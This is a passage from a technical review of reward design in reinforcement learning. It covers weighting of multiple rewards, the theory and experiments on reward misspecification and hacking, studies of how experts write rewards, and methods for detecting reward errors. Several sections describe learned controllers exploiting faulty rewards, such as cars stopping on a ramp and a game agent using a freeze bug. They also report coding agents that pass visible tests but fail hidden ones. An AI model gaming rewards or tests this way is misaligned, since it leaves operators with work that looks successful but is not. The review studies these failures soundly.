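| Training problems | Check alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

Tao and colleagues also compared HERO with training on rewards from two language models that judged answers as right or wrong. After training on hard-to-verify problems, HERO scored 56.5, and the models trained with those judges scored 54.0 and 54.5. HERO's lead was smallest with these training problems, and it came entirely from one of the two tests. On the other, HardVerify-Math, HERO scored 59.0, and training with the reward model alone scored 59.2.

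This is probably because the check had rejected the model's sample answers on these problems. If it also rejected most answers during training, HERO had to rely mainly on the reward model. Training on easy-to-verify problems gave much better results even on the hard-to-verify tests. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one did not help on HardVerify-Math, where the score fell from 73.2 to 71.4.

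### Normalization also sets weights

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that normalizing each reward is still a form of implicit weighting. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that earn it. After normalization, the difference between earning the reward and missing it is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

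Dividing a pass/fail reward by its standard deviation multiplies it by 2 when half the answers succeed and by 3.3 when 10% or 90% do. If 90% of answers meet the length limit and 50% are correct, length counts 1.7 times as much as correctness, even though the expert gave both a weight of 1.

The extra weight on a nearly mastered goal can magnify noise. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. They illustrate the danger with four answers scored on one mastered goal and one new goal. Only the first answer succeeds at the new goal, which gives it +1.73 after normalization, but it scores 0.05 below average on the mastered goal, which becomes −1.41. The second answer fails at the new goal (−0.58) but scores 0.05 above average on the mastered one (+1.41). The second answer gets the higher total, 0.83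 to 0.32, because of a tiny difference on the mastered goal that may be due to chance.

He and colleagues' remedy, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), adjusts the weights at every training step. It measures each reward's *coefficient of variation*, its standard deviation divided by its mean, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$w_k\propto\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

For a reward of 0 or 1, this ratio is 3 when 10% of answers succeed and 0.33 when 90% do. The harder goal therefore gets nine times the weight of the nearly mastered one, whereas normalization alone weights them equally. In the four-answer example, if the mastered reward averages 0.95 and the new one gives 1 for success, SAW cuts the mastered reward's weight from 1 to about 0.04, so the first answer scores highest by a clear margin.

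The gains were small. Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for the larger one. On a summarization task, the score rose from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. SAW adds less than 3% to training time, compared with 159–189% for another method that calculates a separate gradient for each reward.

He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards. SAW's weights change if the expert adds a constant to a reward, because this changes the reward's mean but not its standard deviation. A later method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reduces the weight of mastered rewards, and is the same as GDPO without that adjustment.

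### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues' main criticism of changing the weights is that all the rewards still go into one update, where they can conflict. Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate *positive policy* for each reward and a single *negative policy* that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy.

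To choose the next token, PRISM combines the policies' scores for each possible token:

$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

Here z_k⁺ is the score from the positive policy for reward k, and z⁻ is the score from the negative policy. A token's combined score rises if the positive policies favour it and falls if the negative policy does. With three rewards, an operator might use weights of 0.55 for correctness, 0.25 for format and 0.25 for length, and subtract the negative policy's score with a weight of 0.05. The operator can change these weights after training. In a tool-calling test, accuracy was highest when correctness had the largest weight, and the format was most consistent when format had the largest weight.

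PRISM's largest reported gain was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which never used the required format before training. On GPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, the model's answers were in the correct format 81.3% of the time with PRISM, compared with 26.3% with GDPO. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, at 33.0% with PRISM and 28.4% with GDPO, where guessing among four options would give 25%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM's overall score across two science tests was 69.3, compared with 68.7 for GRPO on a simple sum of rewards. On tool calling, PRISM scored 53.5% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO, and 36.2% on another, compared with 36.4%.

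The separation is only partial, because every positive policy updates the same shared network. Gradients can still conflict there, as they do in the robot controllers that keep their objectives separate. PRISM also needs more computation to use after training, because it has to run every policy for each token. With three rewards, it runs four policies.

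## How do expert-written rewards miss what the operator wants?

Suppose the operator of a positioning machine wants it to follow its target closely without wearing out, and values each policy at its tracking score minus half its wear score. The expert's reward measures tracking alone. Training could produce either of two policies:

| Policy | Tracking | Wear | Expert's reward | Operator's value |
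|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

B earns the highest reward, but the operator would choose A. A better learning algorithm can't fix this, because an algorithm that finds B has correctly maximised the reward it was given.

A rough correction would be enough to pick the right policy. If the expert subtracts wear with a weight of w, policy A scores higher when 0.90 − 0.20w is greater than 0.95 − 0.80w, or when w is above about 0.083. The operator's own weight is 0.5, so the expert could set the weight almost six times too low and still get the right policy. With more policies to choose from, smaller errors in the weight would matter.

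### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort such errors into three types, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites their scheme. Their examples come from road traffic:

- *Wrong weights:* the reward covers the right objectives but misjudges their relative importance. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the reward penalises acceleration too little.
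- *Wrong measure:* the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error.
- *Wrong scope:* the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or period. If it covers only highways, the controller can push congestion onto local streets.

All three types of error could occur in the heated room example. The expert might set the energy weight too low, use air temperature as the measure of comfort, or measure only one room of a six-room house. The types overlap. Leaving out wear is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues class a similar omission, of political cost, as a wrong measure.

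To see which errors do harm, they wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. Each task had a *true* reward, which stood for what the operator wants. They trained programs on the faulty rewards, scored them on the true ones, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
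| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
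| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and the drop was sudden in four of those five. Three of the four errors in the weights did no harm, compared with one of the four wrong measures. This is consistent with the positioning machine, where a weight could be far off without changing the choice. But Pan and colleagues picked these nine faults by hand, so the counts do not measure how often real rewards fail.

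The "no" verdict also applies only to network size. In a separate test of training length, using the Riverraid case with the wrong weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. An error that looks harmless could therefore still become harmful in a longer run.

### Why more capable programs did worse

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the program controls some of them. The operator wants short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

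A reward based on average speed can be higher when a car stops on the ramp and never arrives than when it merges. In an invented example with 20 cars, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second if the car stops, so the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25, so the average is 25.

The drop was sudden partly because stopping is a different strategy from merging, not a slightly worse version of it. An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen reward and commute times improve together, with no warning of what a larger network would do.

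In the epidemic task, the program raised or lowered social-distancing rules each day. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which improved both objectives in the reward by keeping hospital use and the average severity of the rules low. The true reward also counted political cost, and it fell because the strict rules arrived before the public could see much sign of infection.

Whether the reward in the insulin case was wrong depends even more on the operator's objective. The reward measured a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than it saved. Many doctors would call this result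 a success, but a patient who can't afford the insulin would see it as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles on the same simulator, with the patient's health as the true reward and a faulty reward that put the cost of insulin first.

A faulty reward can also improve the outcome the operator wants. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score, the true reward. Some programs instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes failures like this, which come from a loophole in the environment, from failures of the reward itself, but adds that the boundary is fuzzy because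 the environment and the reward together define the task.

A reward can track the true objective closely and still be exploited, though an expert might expect it to be safe. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the written reward and the true objective over 30 runs of each controller. It was positive in most cases, often strongly, including for controllers that had learned to exploit the reward. Among the cases they checked, it was negative only when the written reward used speed in place of commute time.

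*SpecBench* (2026) found evidence of the opposite effect of capability in language models. It gave coding agents long programming tasks with visible tests and scored the results on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests, but stronger models lost less. One likely reason for the difference from the traffic controller is that a coding agent also reads a written specification, and a stronger model is better at working out what its writer intended. The traffic controller had no description of its task beyond the reward, so extra capability could only help it raise the reward.

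### When is a reward exploitable in principle?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the expert's reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the operator's. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

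Policies A and B are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no change in policy that raises the expert's reward can lower the operator's.

A reward can leave out something the operator wants and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot just picks which rooms to clean, a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward can also ignore small differences in value between rooms. Equal rewards for all three are unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because they then rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen.

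The rewards in these examples become hackable once policies can be random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this is worth 1.5 to the owner but earns 0.5 under the reward that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic instead raises that reward to 1 but lowers the value to the owner to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. In any task with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable on the set of all *stochastic* policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if one reward gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

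A reward can rank individual policies as the operator does and still misrank a mixture of them. Suppose three policies are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the operator and earn 0, 0.8 and 1 under the reward. A policy that follows the best of the three in 65% of runs and the worst in the rest scores 0.65 on both scales, so it is better than the middle policy for the operator but worse under the reward. To rule out every such case, the gaps between policies must be in the same proportion under both rewards. Multiplying the operator's reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based hint preserves these proportions, but an error in a weight usually does not.

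The mixture must keep the same choice for a whole run. Extending the result to policies that choose again at every step requires a longer proof based on each policy's *visit counts*, which are how often it takes each action in each state.

The problem remains even if an expert considers only good policies, expecting training to discard the bad ones. The theorem holds for any set that contains some policy together with all small variations of it. Examples include the set of all near-optimal policies and the set of policies that are almost deterministic.

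For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an unhackable reward that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the operator does. For instance, it can treat two policies as equal when the operator slightly prefers one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. With only A and B, they always do, and the result fails because any reward that separates the two either ranks them as the operator does or reverses them.

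The finite result establishes only that such a reward exists, not that the expert's reward is one. A tracking reward that omits wear is a counterexample, even with just two policies. The result also does not cover a neural network during training, because the network can usually vary its action probabilities continuously. It does apply to an operator choosing among ten finished controllers, but that operator could measure wear on all ten instead.

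A hackable reward does not necessarily cause trouble either. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, even if the operator would barely notice the difference between them or training would never reach either one. The definition also counts cases where excellent policies earn little reward, although training is unlikely to find such policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

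### How experts arrive at their rewards

The theory does not specify which errors experts make in practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving programs and examined ten of them closely, often by writing to the authors. All eight groups of authors who described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a program, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

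Knox and colleagues tested the finished rewards with simple comparisons. In one, a car either stays parked or drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards they could evaluate, seven gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher return.

A second test asked how many crashes each reward would tolerate before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a completed 10 km trip earns 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −100. Driving then breaks even at one crash per completed trip, or one every 15 km. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the crash would have to earn about −10 million. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times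 as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty is realistic, a program that drives badly at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the low penalty is a temporary aid to learning instead of part of the task.

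Hints were common in the papers, and few came with safeguards. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues closely examined the papers behind eight of those 13 rewards, and none separated the hints from the true objective. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. In one paper, the researchers noted that their racing car missed the best line because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

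Trial and error does catch some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these papers' rewards, such as cars circling to collect a bonus, and think the designers had probably noticed and removed them. They worry that the expert adjusts the reward to suit one algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads, and then uses it elsewhere.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested that concern in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, where a thirsty animal cannot eat. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the animal is hungry and whether it is thirsty.

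Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning with 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by how long the animal was fed, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. Comparing four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. The researchers averaged only ten runs per reward, and random variation between runs lowers such correlations, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

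One expert's reward worked well with the algorithm DDQN, and the animal was fed for 232,055 of a million training steps. With A2C, another standard algorithm, it was fed for 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this case because it was extreme, so they repeated it 30 times. The averages were closer, at about 139,000 steps for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, but the difference was still large.

Thirty people then had an hour to train the best animal they could. Most were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" was a broad label here. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added hints to it.

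For 25 of the 30 participants, the final reward had the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners. When they were in opposite corners, this was true for only 14. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. With food nearby, the best policy under this reward is to go and eat. With food far away, the best policy is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step while hungry. On the smaller grid, the longest walk takes nine steps, and the animal has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each one, so it has only about a 39% chance of reaching the food before it becomes too thirsty to eat.

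Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how 83% of participants chose rewards: they rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. For example, being hungry but not thirsty would rate higher than being hungry and thirsty. A learning program adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good situation that lasts can be worth more than the goal. Only 30% of participants mentioned this accumulation. The checkpoint bonus fails for the same reason, because it made looping worth more than reaching the goal.

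Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. However, they counted a participant as overfitting if any reward the person had tried earlier clearly beat the final one under any of three standard algorithms, so a participant who had simply chosen badly would also count. The computer experiments are better evidence that a reward can suit one algorithm and fail with another.

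A newer study found that people also struggle when they can't train a program between attempts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a lunar lander's reward. They could watch pairs of landings that an expert had compared and see the return their weights gave each landing. Five participants had only this information, and they adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. Programs trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of tests. The standard error was also 20 points, which is consistent with one reward that almost always worked and four that almost never did.

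Findings like these support the proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) to treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wants rather than a complete statement of it.

### Controllers that operators do not recognise

Operators may also care about how a controller reaches its results. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a controller for the heating network of a research factory. The network has a boiler, a storage tank, and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity. The reward was a weighted sum of running costs and penalties for temperature errors, frequent starts and short runs. The engineers set the penalty weights by reference to the existing rule-based controller.

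The learned controller never used one of the two gas units. It kept the storage tank always active and often switched it between charging and discharging. This kept the system stable but did little to exploit changes in the electricity price, which was one of the tank's purposes. Lademann and colleagues write that behaviour so unlike the familiar rules may make operators less willing to accept a controller, even one that performs well. This is their judgement as engineers, since they did not survey or interview operators.

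Operators' acceptance matters because they may switch off a controller they distrust. None of the penalties in this reward covered acceptance. An expert could add a penalty for departing from familiar patterns, but would give up some of the improvements that justified training a new controller.

The measurements help to separate errors in the reward from other failures:

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real plant: rules | Real plant: learned |
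|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Average run of the gas units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller earned more reward than the old rules but cut the gas units' average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4. Whether the reward's weights were wrong depends on the operator's priorities. An operator who worries about repairs might prefer the old rules, because longer runs mean less wear. Another might accept the shorter runs for an 18% lower cost, since the average is still above the manufacturer's minimum of three hours.

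The failure on the real plant has a different cause. The learned controller let the temperature fall much further short of its target than the rule-based controller did, and it also earned a lower total reward, so the reward ranked the two controllers as an operator probably would. Lademann and colleagues attribute the worse performance mainly to differences between the simulator and the plant, which changing the reward weights would not remove. The exact differences in performance are uncertain because the real test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different conditions.

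### An imperfect reward can still train a useful controller

By Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every practical reward is hackable, even very good ones such as the reward with a thirst penalty that worked best in Singh and colleagues' original grid world. Two animals that never eat have equal fitness, but if only one of them drinks, it gets more reward. The reward and fitness therefore rank some policies differently, so by the theorem they are a hackable pair.

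Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that is closer to an operator's concerns. They start from a *base policy*, such as the present controller or typical human behaviour, and require the faulty reward to be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on the faulty reward produces a policy that is worse than the base policy by the true reward. Whether the reward that omits wear causes hacking therefore depends on the base policy. Policy B, worth 0.55, is a small improvement if the operator's present controller is worth 0.50, but is worse than the controller if that is worth 0.70.

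They also worked out how far a program can safely follow such a reward. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each improvement over that policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

$$\text{true improvement}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\text{improvement in the faulty reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. The bound applies as long as the new policy stays within situations that the base policy sometimes meets. The square root allows for the part of the faulty reward that is unrelated to the true one, which a policy can exploit only by behaving differently from the base policy.

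With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a gain of one standard deviation in the faulty reward guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the new policy departs further, to χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the same gain no longer guarantees any true gain. This explains how a car can learn to block a ramp even though speed and short commutes usually go together. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in ordinary traffic is no guide to what happens when a car does.

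Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Faulty reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
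| Faulty reward, close to base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the faulty reward alone produced very poor policies in all three tasks. With the penalty added, training on the same rewards improved on the base policy in every task. The improvement was about 84% of that available from the true reward in traffic and 86% in insulin dosing, but only 11% in the epidemic task.

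These are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. An operator who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The method also needs a base policy that is already acceptable, which many plants have in their existing rules. Operators may more readily accept a controller that stays close to those rules, although Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this.

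## How can people find and correct errors in a reward?

Trial and error can reveal a reward's faults only in the situations the expert tries. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible, but tests the reward only on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward does not penalise, and the shortest route to the target crosses it.

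Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to introduce *inverse reward design*, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted in the training environment. The training maps had no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same routes. The engineer's choice of reward is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

### From one reward to a range of possible aims

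The method describes each possible aim by a set of weights w on measured quantities, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares on a route. Let φ̃ be the average of those quantities on the routes the robot takes in the training environment under the written reward w̃. The method assumes that the engineer tends to write rewards that lead to good routes according to the true weights w\*:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

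The number β expresses how reliable the engineer is. At β = 0, the choice of reward is random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible aim:

$$P(w^*=w\mid \tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of the aim before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the engineer could have written, so that an aim does not become more probable just because all routes score highly under it.

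Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. Each dirt square has a penalty of 1, and each grass square has a penalty of either 1 or 3. The engineer can write one of two rewards, each leading to a different route, and picks the one that leads over the dirt. With β = 1, the engineer would make this choice with probability 99.8% if the grass penalty is 3 (the dirt route is then worth −6 and the grass route −12), but only 11.9% if it is 1 (−6 and −4). If the two grass penalties were equally likely before the engineer chose, the choice raises the probability that the penalty is 3 from 50% to 89%.

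The penalty for a lava square might be 1 or 50. Neither training route contains lava, so the written reward is equally probable under either penalty and the odds stay at 50:50. On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or go around on six squares of dirt. It compares the routes by their worst plausible total reward, −100 for the lava and −6 for the dirt, and goes around.

Planning for the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. If a lava square were equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its average value would be zero and the robot would cross it. Worst-case planning also has a problem, because the worst case depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried different baselines for setting that zero, and measuring each candidate against the routes taken in training worked best.

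In simulations where 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava, the robot entered lava less often with this method than when it followed the written reward literally. The robot did so even without a lava detector, using 50 raw sensor readings whose pattern depended on the terrain. Both approaches did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

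The method depends on strong assumptions. The written reward has to work well in the training environment, so the method would not help if a reward for average traffic speed already made cars stop on the ramp during training. The true aim has to be close to one of the candidates. The designer's errors also have to be random, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of using ratings of situations as rewards.

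Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to be asking the designer further questions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead applies caution during training, by optimizing policies against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

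### A separate reward for each environment

A designer can also supply more evidence by writing more rewards. When an engineer adjusts a single reward, a change that fixes one test environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the rewards by multiplying their probabilities:

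$$P(w\mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,M_i)$$

Here M_i is the i-th environment. For a robot arm working in a home, a reward written for a room with a vase narrows down the penalty for approaching vases, which a reward written for a room without one leaves undetermined. The robot then plans with the average of the remaining possibilities.

Ratner and colleagues tested this in two online studies. In one, 30 participants set terrain weights for five grid maps. In the other, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller. Some of that gain could have come from the inference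 instead of the separate rewards, so they applied the same inference to the single reward. On the grid maps, this improved the single reward's results, but the separate rewards still did better.

In follow-up experiments on the grid maps, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for lost performance. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the trade-off was already easy, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The reduction in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

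Easy environments also provide less information. If many different rewards produce the right route on a map, a designer finds one quickly, but finding it does little to narrow down the true weights.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct route and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. This made the results comparable, but participants did not have to decide what the robot should do, which may be the hardest part of designing a real reward.

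### Searching for environments that expose errors

The designer still has to choose which environments to test. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program propose them. After each revision of the reward, the program looks for the environment M in which the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty about the true weights the most:

$$f(M)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w\mid \text{designer's answer in }M)\big]$$

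H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the lava example, 50:50 odds are one bit of uncertainty. Another map without lava would remove none of it. A map where the robot can either cross two lava squares or go around on six dirt squares would remove about 0.93 bits, because the designer's preferred route would almost settle the question.

He and Dragan tested their method for choosing environments on a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms. With simulated designers, the method improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already fixed, whereas the method proposed environments such as a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

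They then asked 14 robotics experts from their institution to revise rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. In several of the proposals that experts rated the clearest failures, the car broke none of the rules, and in some it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search that only counted rule violations would not have found these cases.

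The method saves the designer's time by using more computation. In each round, the program must plan a route for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment, so 100 of each means 10,000 planning problems. This is feasible with a fast planner, but not if each combination needs hours of reinforcement learning. The program is also limited to proposing environments within the range it has been given, so if that range contains no lava, the search will not find the missing penalty.

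### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

An expert can also check a reward without training anything, by comparing how the reward and a person rank the same examples of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced a score for this in 2025, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the score, and neither does adding a potential-based hint if the compared examples start from the same conditions.

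In the paper's example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips averages 4 per trip, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, but a person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Lowering the return for a crash to −100 raises the score to 1, because the risky driver's average falls to −1. But a driver who crashes on 1% of trips would still average 8.9. If the person would rather leave the car parked than accept that risk, the reward is still wrong, and the score does not reflect the error because nobody compared those two options. The examples therefore need to cover a wide range of behaviour.

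The 2025 paper tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the grid world with the hungry and thirsty animal. When they saw only the formulas, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw the score.

In their lunar lander study, Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on the harder job of setting eight weights. The five practitioners described earlier worked without the score, and six others saw it after every change.

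| Measure | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad by trained programs | 20% | 63% |
| Average adjustments to the weights | 50 | 44 |
| Average final score | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with 11 participants, the result depends heavily on a few people. Participants who saw the score also reported about 30% less mental workload. They still made almost as many adjustments, so the main benefit was a better reward.

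A high score did not guarantee a good controller. The coefficient measures agreement about behaviour, not how easily a program can learn from the reward. Programs trained on one participant's reward, which scored 0.68, never landed on the pad, while those trained on another's, which scored 0.62, always did. A third reward scored 0.73, but its programs succeeded in only 17% of tests. That reward gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so it probably ranked finished landings well but gave too little guidance during training.

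Muslimani and colleagues also used a program to fit the eight weights to 148 comparisons by maximising a smooth version of the score. The resulting controllers landed on the pad in 70% of tests, about as often as controllers from participants who had seen the score. Controllers trained with the lander's standard reward landed on the pad in 100% of tests.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

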